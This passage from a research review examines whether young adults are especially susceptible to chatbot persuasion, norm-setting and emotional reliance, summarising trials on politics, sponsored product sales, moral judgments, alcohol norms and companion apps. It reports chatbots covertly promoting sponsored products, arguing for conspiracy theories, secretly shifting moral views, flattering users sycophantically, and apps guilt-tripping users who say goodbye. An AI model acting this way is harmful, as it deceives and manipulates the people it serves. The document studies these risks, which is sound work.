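Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered again about political issues, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The impressionable years hypothesis is about lasting attitudes, so an age difference that remained after several months would matter more than an immediate one. But a difference between age groups would be very hard to detect when the average effect is only 1.9 points.

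### Age or something that comes with it

People who disagree with a chatbot at the start can shift further towards its position. In the 2025 British trials, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 points overall. Young and older adults start from different positions on many issues, so either group may look more persuadable depending on the topic. For example, a chatbot that argues for cutting pensions to pay for student grants may shift pensioners further simply because more of them opposed the idea to begin with.

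People may also be easier to persuade about subjects they know little about. A 20-year-old who has never had a mortgage may accept a chatbot's claims about interest rates more readily than her mother would, but her mother may be easier to mislead about student visas. If lack of knowledge makes people easier to persuade, a chatbot should take extra care whenever the subject is new to the user.

Trust in AI is another candidate, because it ranked first in Canada and also appeared in a study that followed people over time. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 people talk to a chatbot four times about topics such as climate change. Those who reported changing their opinions more tended to trust AI more, be more agreeable and extraverted, and enjoy thinking hard. The researchers did not single out age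 among these traits.

Young adults would not necessarily score highest on trust. Americans under 30 are the most confident in using chatbots but the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society. A young adult may know how to get a good answer from a chatbot and still doubt the company behind it.

### How much a difference of three points would mean

Suppose a chatbot shifts young adults by 12 points on average and older adults by 9. Suppose also that individual shifts in both groups have a standard deviation of 20 points, so about two-thirds of people are within 20 points of their group's average. These figures are invented.

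If one person is picked at random from each group, the difference between their shifts (younger minus older) averages 3 points and has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the chance that the younger person moves further is Φ(3 / 28.3), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. That is about 54 per cent, only slightly above even odds.

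Age would therefore be a poor way to identify the people chatbots persuade most easily. A difference of 3 points could still matter across a whole population. If it were a difference of 3 percentage points in the share of people voting yes in a referendum, it would mean 30,000 extra yes votes among a million young adults. An election regulator and a company deciding how to treat one user could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same figures.

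A difference of this size is also hard to detect. With the same spread of 20 points, a trial that divided people equally between a chatbot and a control group would need about 5,600 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, even if half of them were young adults. If only an eighth were young adults, it would need about 12,700. The Polish experiment had 2,118 participants in total, spread across four versions of the chatbot. The British trials of 2025, however, were large enough to detect such a difference in political persuasion.

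### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Young adults might also be more exposed to persuasion because they talk to chatbots so much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups, each of which used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without saying that it was trying to persuade. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

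Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. So heavy use alone doesn't seem to produce much political influence. The result is an average across all participants on one economic policy, which some people may rarely have mentioned. It doesn't show how eight weeks would affect a first-time voter who keeps asking a chatbot which party to support.

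Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through a political debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly points out that political campaigns everywhere can now use these systems, yet there is no sign of the effects that experiments would predict. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, did find in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but advertisements reach people who never asked for them.

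For young adults, the important question may be how often they start persuasive conversations themselves. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A student who prepares for a seminar by asking a chatbot for the best case against her own view may change her mind and have no reason to complain, but she would have one if the chatbot had secretly been working for a political party.

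### Selling to people who think they are getting advice

Hidden persuasion works much better when the user has asked for a recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 American readers each chose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest.

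| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book (%) |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4 |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8 |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2 |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. So presenting the books through a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told it to promote the sponsored ones. It did this partly by raising doubts about the other books or describing them flatly, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it used these tactics more. Fewer than one in four people who talked to the openly promotional, unlabelled chatbot noticed any bias.

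Salvi and colleagues compared interfaces and models, so their results show how strongly chatbots can sell but not whether they sell better to young adults. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) did compare ages in *LLM-Generated Ads*. They showed 800 Americans two advertisements for an imaginary phone, one made by AI and one by people, and asked which they preferred. The share choosing the AI version was 62.5 per cent at ages 18 to 24, 63.2 per cent among those over 65 and slightly lower in the other groups, and age had no significant effect. But only 32 participants were aged 18 to 24, which gives a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and the study measured which advertisement people preferred rather than whether they would buy the phone.

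An e-book costs a few dollars, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Using the same technique to sell a student loan or a credit card could do lasting damage, which is a reason to restrict hidden promotion of financial products, whatever the customer's age.

The "Sponsored" labels reduced sales by less than 6 points, which was not statistically significant. A fuller warning worked better in a political trial. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants, before the conversation, saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and showed its instructions word for word. The card reduced the estimated persuasive effect by at least 2 points on each of the 60 British policy issues. The two results may differ because of the kind of warning or because of the subject, since people may be more guarded when deciding on a tax policy than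 when looking for a novel.

### Young people judge false news worse, but older people share more of it

Persuasion is a greater concern when the claims are false. In 2024, Mubashir Sultan and colleagues combined 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether news headlines were true. Older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones. They were also more inclined to call any headline false, which may explain part of what looks like good judgment in some tests. But they still had an advantage when the researchers measured the two tendencies separately.

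The pattern is reversed on social media. Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker studied what Americans posted on Facebook during the 2016 presidential campaign. Most people shared nothing from websites known for false news, but those over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from those sites as the youngest adults did.

Both findings can be true, because people share articles for reasons other than believing them, and may post a story without checking it to annoy opponents or please friends. Older Facebook users may also see more false stories, and participants in experiments are told to judge whether headlines are accurate, while people reading a news feed are not. Neither result alone shows that one age group is more gullible than the other.

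A chatbot differs from both settings because it can answer the user's objections and produce more claims than anyone could check. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could barely tell when a conversation partner was making false claims. The correlation between the share of claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had made things up was only 0.05. Any skill that older adults have in judging headlines may therefore help them little against a fluent chatbot.

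In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Some chatbots argued for the theory and others against it, and both kinds changed people's beliefs substantially. People whose chatbot argued for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people whose chatbot argued against it.

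A correction afterwards reversed the harm. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and a company can give that instruction without knowing its users' ages.

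## How young adults learn what is normal, from media and from chatbots

People also change their habits without hearing an argument for the change. A student who drinks two beers on a Friday when she starts university may be drinking six by December because everyone around her seems to. This is norm modelling, which means watching or listening to others and learning from them what is usual or approved. Those others can include film characters, influencers and possibly chatbots.

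### From watching to copying

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed social learning theory in the 1960s and 1970s to explain how people learn behaviour by watching others. In an experiment he published in 1965, young children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the attacker punished copied the attack less. When Bandura then offered all the children treats for showing what the adult had done, the difference disappeared. All the children had learned the behaviour, but whether they used it depended on the consequences they expected.

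The process starts with what the new student notices, and she notices the loud third-years at the bar more than the neighbours who stayed in. She infers that people here drink a lot and that nobody minds. The next Friday she orders what the third-years order. She will probably do it again if they make room for her at the table, but she may not if she is sick and they avoid her. Her idea of a normal Friday comes from the people who were easiest to notice, so it may be wrong from the start.

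She has formed one belief about what others do, called a descriptive norm, and another about what they approve of, called an injunctive norm. The two can differ. For example, she might think that most students get drunk but also that most disapprove of it. According to *Drinking Over the Lifespan*, beliefs about what others drink have more influence on students who also think that others approve, and on those who identify with the group.

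### What students believe about each other's drinking

Students in many countries overestimate how much their peers drink. *Smartphone-Based Intervention Targeting Norms and Risk Perception Among University Students* (Studer, 2025) analysed a trial of 1,770 Swiss students with unhealthy drinking habits, whose average age was 22. Each student estimated what percentage of people of their age and sex drank more than they did, and the researchers compared the estimates with national surveys. About 78 per cent overestimated the figure by more than five percentage points. For example, a man might say that half of Swiss men his age drink more than he does when only a fifth do.

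Students who give higher estimates of how much others drink also tend to drink more, and the link is strongest for estimates about close friends. This doesn't prove that the estimates cause the drinking, because heavy drinkers may choose friends who drink or assume that other people are like them. They may also be right about their friends and wrong only about the country as a whole.

The link also appears among older people. *Do Drinking Norms, Motives, and Drinking Behaviors Differ by Age Group*, a study of Korean women, found that beliefs about how much other people drank were the strongest predictor of a woman's own drinking in every age group, especially the younger ones.

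### Correcting the estimate

If students drink more because they overestimate how much their peers drink, telling them the true amount should make them drink less. *Cognitive-Affective Change Mechanisms in Personalized Normative Feedback* explains that this kind of feedback shows a heavy drinker that other students drink less than he does, and less than he thinks they do. A man who has 14 drinks a week and guesses that his peers have 12 might learn that they have six.

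Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, assessed 70 trials of this and similar methods, involving 44,958 students. In Cochrane's *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own* (2015), David Foxcroft and colleagues converted the average effects into everyday measures.

| Four months or more after the feedback | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks per week | 13.7 | 12.8 |
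| Students who binge drink in a given month (%) | 43.9 | 41.2 |
| Highest blood alcohol level (%) | 0.144 | 0.135 |

These effects are between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations. Foxcroft and colleagues judged them too small to matter for policy or practice, and warned that weaknesses in the trials might have exaggerated them. A reduction of nearly one drink a week might still be worth having if it costs almost nothing. The method of delivery also made some difference. Campus-wide marketing campaigns had no effect on how often students drank, while individual feedback given in person cut drinking days from about 2.7 to 2.4 a week.

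*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025), a more recent review, is less encouraging. It combined 89 studies in which 85,759 people received messages about what others do or approve of, on subjects such as diet, vaccination and alcohol. The average effect was 0.14 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this reduced the average to 0.01. University students had seemed more responsive than other people, but that difference also disappeared after the correction, so it may have reflected which studies were published.

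Most of these studies tested a single message or a short series. The largest effect with a precise estimate, 0.99 standard deviations, came from a statewide media campaign that ran for 15 months. A chatbot that someone uses every day is more like that campaign than like a single message, so the average effect may understate the effect of repeated contact. But the campaign was one exceptional result, and eight weeks of covert political argument from a chatbot barely changed people's opinions.

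### How much of the effect comes from the corrected belief

The Swiss trial also tested why feedback works. Half the students received an app that compared their drinking with their peers' and described the health risks. The average at the start was 8.6 drinks a week. After six months, the students with the app were having 0.85 fewer drinks a week than the control group.

Studer estimated that corrected beliefs about peers' drinking accounted for 14 per cent of the total effect. After three months, students with the app put a typical peer's drinking 0.80 drinks a week lower than the control group did. Students later had 0.15 fewer drinks for each drink a week by which their estimate was lower, which gives a reduction of 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 drinks. The share was 17 per cent among students who had overestimated their peers' drinking to begin with. Changes in students' views of how risky their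 own drinking was explained none of the effect.

The remaining 86 per cent must have come from something else, possibly the app's tools for setting limits, tracking drinking and calculating blood alcohol level. Only 468 of the 884 students with access opened the part with the feedback. The 14 per cent is also uncertain, because the researchers randomised who got the app but not whose beliefs changed. A student who already meant to cut down may have been readier to believe the figures.

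Nearly all this research concerns students, mostly those on courses longer than two years. Duckworth, Morrison and Lee (2025), in *Alcohol and Cannabis Perceived Descriptive and Injunctive Norms, Personal Use, and Consequences*, point out that two-year colleges enrol 35 per cent of American undergraduates but researchers have rarely studied substance use there. A 20-year-old who works full-time may compare herself with colleagues twice her age.

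### Advertisements, films and photographs

Young adults also see other people's habits on screens. *Association between exposure to digital alcohol marketing and alcohol use* (Donaldson, Russell and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies with 62,703 participants. People who had seen alcohol marketing online had 1.75 times the odds of having drunk in the past month, and 1.80 times the odds of binge drinking, compared with people who had not. The odds are the share of people who drank divided by the share who didn't. If 40 per cent of the people who saw no marketing drank, 1.75 times the odds means that about 54 per cent of those who saw it did.

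These figures probably overstate what marketing does. Of the 31 studies, 26 measured marketing and drinking at the same time, and only one was an experiment. A student who likes beer may follow breweries on social media, and the service's algorithm will then show her more posts like theirs. Drinkers may also remember advertisements better. Some studies counted liking or sharing a brand's posts as exposure, and keen drinkers are the most likely to do that.

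Experiments avoid these problems because researchers decide who sees what. In one, 244 Dutch students aged 18 to 29 watched an hour of the romantic comedy *What Happens in Vegas*, with or without its drinking scenes, while researchers measured how much they drank. *Immediate effects of alcohol marketing communications and media portrayals on consumption* (Stautz, Brown and colleagues, 2016) combined 13 such results. Alcohol advertisements increased immediate drinking by 0.20 standard deviations. People shown drinking scenes in films and television drank 0.16 standard deviations more, but that difference could have been due to chance.

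A standard conversion, d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π, puts the survey and experimental results on the same scale. The surveys' odds ratio of 1.75 becomes a d of 0.31, so the effect of advertisements in experiments is about two-thirds the size of the correlation in surveys. The comparison is rough, because the experiments measured drinking over an hour or two and the surveys covered a whole month. Such short experiments would also miss any effect that builds up over years of advertising.

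*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Alcohol Marketing Exposure, Alcohol Use, and Purchases* describes a study closer to ordinary life, which followed university students from day to day. After days when they saw more alcohol marketing, they were more likely to drink and to buy alcohol. The marketing came before the drinking, but a student may look at drinks offers because they already have a party coming up.

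Research on other subjects has found effects of a similar size. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results on media that glorify risk, such as racing games and films about dangerous stunts, and found an average effect on risk-taking of 0.41 standard deviations. The effect was larger for games, where people take part, than for films and music. A meta-analysis of 77 studies found that images of very thin women had an effect of 0.28 on women's dissatisfaction with their bodies, according to *Gender differences in gaze patterns to Instagram influencer body parts*.

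Images can also have the opposite effect. In *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023) showed 226 people Instagram pictures for three minutes. Those who saw conventional beauty ideals became less satisfied with their bodies, while those who saw a variety of body shapes became more satisfied.

The clearest age differences researchers have found are between teenagers and adults. Donaldson and colleagues found that the link between marketing and drinking in the past month was stronger among adolescents. In a 2002 review of 25 experiments, Lisa Groesz and colleagues found that pictures of thin models had a larger effect on participants under 19. Neither result shows that a 22-year-old is more affected than a 35-year-old. Stautz and colleagues planned to compare age groups but lacked the data, and every participant in their combined results on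 drinking was a student.

### Whether a chatbot can show people what is normal

A chatbot can supply in words the information that young adults get from watching other people drink or use drugs. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that he uses a friend's stimulant pills to get through exams. If it replies that plenty of students do this, it gives him a descriptive norm. If it calls his choice understandable, he may take that as approval, an injunctive norm. A friendly reply may also act as reinforcement, making him more likely to bring up the subject again. A companion character that talks about its own wild nights is closer to a character in a film, except that the user takes part in the story, as players do in a game.

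A chatbot might influence young adults, since a humanlike computer agent shifted their preferences in one of the experiments described earlier. However, other people's ratings of kind acts did not significantly change young adults' own ratings. Norms also have more influence when they come from a group people identify with, and a student may not see a chatbot as a peer.

People write more about wild parties than about quiet evenings, so a chatbot trained on their writing might overestimate how much students drink, as students themselves do. But its training data also include the surveys that correct this mistake, so it might equally well give the right figure.

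Chatbots seem to approve of users' behaviour too readily. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 models and people responded to accounts of personal conflicts and other problems. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who talked to an overly agreeable model or read its replies were surer that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. A user who relies on such a model to learn what others would think will get an overly favourable answer.

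### Five minutes on right and wrong

Two teams published experiments in April 2026 on whether chatbots can change moral judgments, which are close to injunctive norms because they concern what people should do. One of the papers, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), studied young adults. Its 53 participants were recruited at the University of Hong Kong and had an average age of 22.8.

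Participants rated eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After four of the ratings, participants spent five minutes discussing the situation with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their minds. It brought up excuses, such as pressure on the manager, if they had given him a 7, and drew attention to the harm if they had given him a 3. After the other four ratings, they chatted with a different chatbot about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

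Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, average ratings of the situations that the chatbot tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.83 and 1.05 standard deviations. The chatbot also pushed 26 people the other way, and their average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings in the neutral condition did not change significantly, and the chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

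The apparent growth over two weeks is doubtful. People who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a more ordinary one later, even if no one has tried to persuade them. This happened in the neutral condition, where ratings above 5 had also fallen by the follow-up. The gap between the persuaded and unpersuaded ratings therefore narrowed, even though the persuaded ratings stayed low.

The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale. Any conversation that made people reconsider an extreme rating might have had the same effect, and chatting about cats gave them no reason to reconsider. A better comparison would have been a chatbot that discussed the manager without taking a side. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they didn't notice the persuasion. But people can like a chatbot and still notice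 that it is trying to persuade them.

### Similar shifts among older adults

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other from consequences, such as saving the most lives. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other half it would not, so both approaches would reject it.

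The researchers used the answers to give each person two scores. If x is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when they do no greater good, and y is the share she rejects when they do, then

weight on consequences = x − y, and weight on rules = y / (1 − (x − y)).

Someone who rejects nine out of ten in the first group and six out of ten in the second scores 0.3 for consequences and about 0.86 (0.6 / 0.7) for rules. If she rejects only four out of ten in the second group, her consequences score rises to 0.5, but her rules score falls only slightly, to 0.8.

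In the first experiment, 124 people with an average age of 32 answered the dilemmas a week before talking to a chatbot, right after each discussion, and again two weeks later. The two groups started out alike. Immediately after the discussions, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their weight on rules and 0.98 in their weight on consequences, each in the direction their chatbot argued. After two weeks, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

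The second experiment had a control group and 274 American participants with an average age of 40. The rule-based chatbot raised the weight participants gave to rules by 0.77 standard deviations, and the other chatbot raised the weight they gave to consequences by 0.67. Lyu and colleagues also estimated that the shift towards rules made people less willing to vote for 11 new policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia, although the chatbots had not tried to persuade anyone about them.

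The three samples had average ages of 23, 32 and 40, so there is no sign that this kind of influence is limited to young adults. But this doesn't show that it affects all ages equally, because the two teams used different chatbots, questions and measures, and Lyu and colleagues did not test whether the effect varied from person to person.

The Hong Kong experiment shows that a chatbot instructed to persuade can shift young adults' moral ratings in a laboratory. The claims that an ordinary chatbot changes what young adults think other people do, and that this changed belief alters their habits, are inferences from research on peers, films and advertisements. For drinking, the link between belief and habit is weak. The claim that young adults learn norms from chatbots more readily than older adults do relies on comparisons that mostly concern teenagers.

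### Chatbots that counsel young drinkers

The same kind of influence can help people. Recovery Research Institute's *Prompting change* describes a 2025 study in which Brian Suffoletto and colleagues built a counselling chatbot for drinkers aged 18 to 25. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and used motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor asks questions that lead people to state their own reasons for changing instead of telling them what to do.

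The 45 participants had at least ten drinks a week and talked to the chatbot once, for between 6 and 11 minutes on average. They rated its ease of use above 80 out of 100, and the researchers found no unsafe replies in the transcripts. In the improved version, about three-quarters of what participants said about whether to change their drinking favoured change. But the researchers had no control group and did not measure whether anyone drank less afterwards. Most participants were white, male and college-educated.

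Trials of human and computer counselling suggest how young adults might respond to a chatbot's advice. *Which interventions for alcohol use should be included in a universal healthcare benefit package*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that screening and brief counselling cut drinking by 0.86 drinks a week among young adults and by 2.51 among adults in general. These figures don't support the idea that young adults are easier to influence, though they come from different trials, and the older participants may have had more drinking to cut.

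*Mechanisms of change for two brief alcohol interventions* reports that some people become defensive when they learn how their drinking compares with other people's, and then cut down less. A chatbot might handle this defensiveness better than a chart, because it can ask a student why he doubts the figures or use numbers from his own university. A rule that barred chatbots from discussing alcohol with anyone under 26 would prevent both.

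## Emotional reliance on chatbots in early adulthood

A student who gets useful advice from a chatbot about her drinking may return to it when she is lonely. She relies on it emotionally if losing it would distress her, or if she turns to it for comfort instead of to other people. Frequent use alone isn't reliance, and a student who chats every evening but still sees her friends may be fine. Less frequent use may still be a problem if she skips lectures for it.

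### How reliance could build

At two in the morning, a first-year student can't sleep after a quarrel with her flatmate. Her friends are in bed, but a chatbot answers within seconds and tells her she was right to be hurt. A week later, it asks whether the flatmate has apologised. By then she may find the chatbot easier to talk to than the flatmate, and talking to the flatmate becomes more awkward the longer she avoids it.

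Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, argue that a chatbot comes to seem like a partner in a relationship when it responds to what the user has just said, remembers earlier conversations and appears to have a personality. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts classified by a language model as relevant to teenagers aged 13 to 17. Some users described guilt or grief over a chatbot they knew was artificial. People who post about such feelings aren't typical users, so the posts show how attachment can develop but not how common it is, least of all among 20-year-olds. Users in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) also described becoming dependent on a chatbot after confiding in it and receiving support. One was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

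Warmer chatbots also tend to be more agreeable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. Its score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest. Giving the model a record of earlier conversations mostly made no difference to how people felt about it, and warm versions seemed more personal even without one.

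Some companion apps also discourage people from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six such apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as appeals to guilt. These tactics increased engagement.

A student who relies on a chatbot for emotional support may see less of other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The loss of contact could also come first, since someone whose friends have moved away may talk to a chatbot more as a result.

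### Why the years after 18 may matter

A student who leaves home loses daily contact with her family and school friends before she has made new friends. When a 22-year-old loses his first job, he also loses his colleagues and his daily routine, and he may have no partner to talk to in the evening. Both have more empty hours than before, which they can fill by talking to a chatbot for free.

An experiment with younger people offers some support for this reasoning. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Those who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred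 the other chatbot or liked both. If loneliness has the same effect at 19, warm chatbots will appeal most to students who haven't yet settled in. But loneliness could also have this effect on older adults, such as a 45-year-old after a divorce.

Mental illness also tends to begin early. Ronald Kessler and colleagues estimated in 2005 that, of Americans who ever have a mental disorder, half first develop it by age 14 and three-quarters by 24. These figures are an argument for protecting children as well as young adults.

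### How many young adults seek support from chatbots

Two American surveys asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought advice from a chatbot when they felt, for example, sad, angry or nervous. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, which had 1,058 respondents. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, which had 1,009.

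| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents who had sought such advice (%) | 13.1 | 19.2 |
| Respondents aged 18 to 21 who had (%) | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| Number of respondents aged 18 to 21 | 147 | 322 |
| Users who did so at least monthly (%) | 65.5 | 42.8 |
| Users who found the advice somewhat or very helpful (%) | 92.7 | 91.7 |

The change among 18- to 21-year-olds is well within the margin of error. Almost all the growth came from those under 18, whose share rose from about 8 to 16 per cent, calculated from the published figures. Regular use does not seem to have grown. In both surveys, between 8 and 9 per cent of all respondents sought advice monthly, calculated by multiplying the share who had sought advice by the share of those who did so monthly. The researchers changed the wording slightly between surveys, which may account for some of the differences.

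In the second survey, 63 per cent of users had told nobody they sought this advice. People who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were also more likely to have asked a chatbot, which means many young people use chatbots alongside professional care. The high helpfulness ratings show that users liked the advice, but a chatbot that flatters people could get the same ratings.

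Neither survey included anyone over 21. In Pew's survey of adults, those under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support. In Britain, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of 2,028 adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Most of these users had used a general assistant, not a companion app. The odds of such use fell by about 2 per cent with each extra year of age. On that estimate, a 20-year-old had about 1.5 times the odds of an otherwise similar 40-year-old (1 / 0.98²⁰), but a 25-year-old and a 26-year-old differed little.

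### The four-week ChatGPT trial

Surveys show who turns to chatbots but not what happens to them afterwards. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

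On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who had personal conversations ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

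Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end of the study. However, they chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have made them both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues found that older participants were more likely to end the trial emotionally dependent, even after allowing for their dependence at the start. Supporters of a standard for young adults would expect the opposite. The finding came from an exploratory analysis of many personal traits, and participants' average age was 40. If their ages followed a bell curve, only about one in nine was under 26. The result counts against the idea that dependence is mainly a problem of youth, but it can't show how 20-year-olds compare with 30-year-olds.

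### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether warmth itself makes people attached. They took Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers, and found a pattern of activity that went with friendly, relationship-seeking replies. They could then add that pattern to the model's activity in any amount:

new activity = original activity + λ × friendliness pattern

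With λ at 1, the model joked, claimed to have had experiences of its own, and showed interest in the user as a friend might. At 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

The warm versions made people sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, and increased their interest in seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. Reliance rose by 2.7 points. Yet the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. Moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) produced the most attachment.

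About 23 per cent of participants came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder each week about stopping. Kirk and colleagues consider this an early sign of dependency. They estimated that discussing personal matters with a warm model, instead of politics with a cold one, would produce this pattern in one extra person for every 11. But they classified people only by whether the two feelings rose or fell, so even a very small change counted, and the label is not a diagnosis.

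The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the people who discussed personal matters were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

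The results held after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for age, but that does not show whether young adults reacted more strongly. Only about an eighth of British adults are aged 18 to 25, so the margin of error around a difference between them and everyone else would be about 8 points, which is larger than the 5.8-point effect. Even if warmth had twice as large an effect on young adults, the trial would not have reliably detected the difference.

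### Trials that found benefit or no effect

In another trial, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion. This suggests that some apparent attachment to chatbots may be the habit of doing something daily. The trial had too few participants to show much about young adults separately.

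Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had about 300 first-year students text another student, text a supportive chatbot or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. Texting another student reduced loneliness, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. This suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for new friends, but not that it makes students lonelier. The trial included only students, so it can't show whether older people would have gained more.

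In a 2024 study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3 per cent said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group and relied on users' own accounts, so the researchers could not establish what would have happened without the app. Still, a standard that kept young adults away from such apps might deprive a few people of support they badly need.

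The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots built to deliver a set course of therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, concludes that these chatbots can reduce symptoms in the short term. It also finds that dependence and lost contact with people have been documented in some groups, but that nobody has measured how often chatbots cause them across the population.

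### What social media research adds

Researchers have studied social media for longer than chatbots and in far more people. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben, Przybylski and colleagues followed 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21 for up to seven years. They tested whether someone who used social media more than usual one year was less satisfied with life than usual the next.

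Orben and colleagues found that higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. At 19, each step up in daily use, for example from under an hour to between one and three hours, predicted a fall of 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. They found no significant link at 18 or 20. They suggest that leaving home and losing touch with friends might explain the result at 19, but they had no data to test this.

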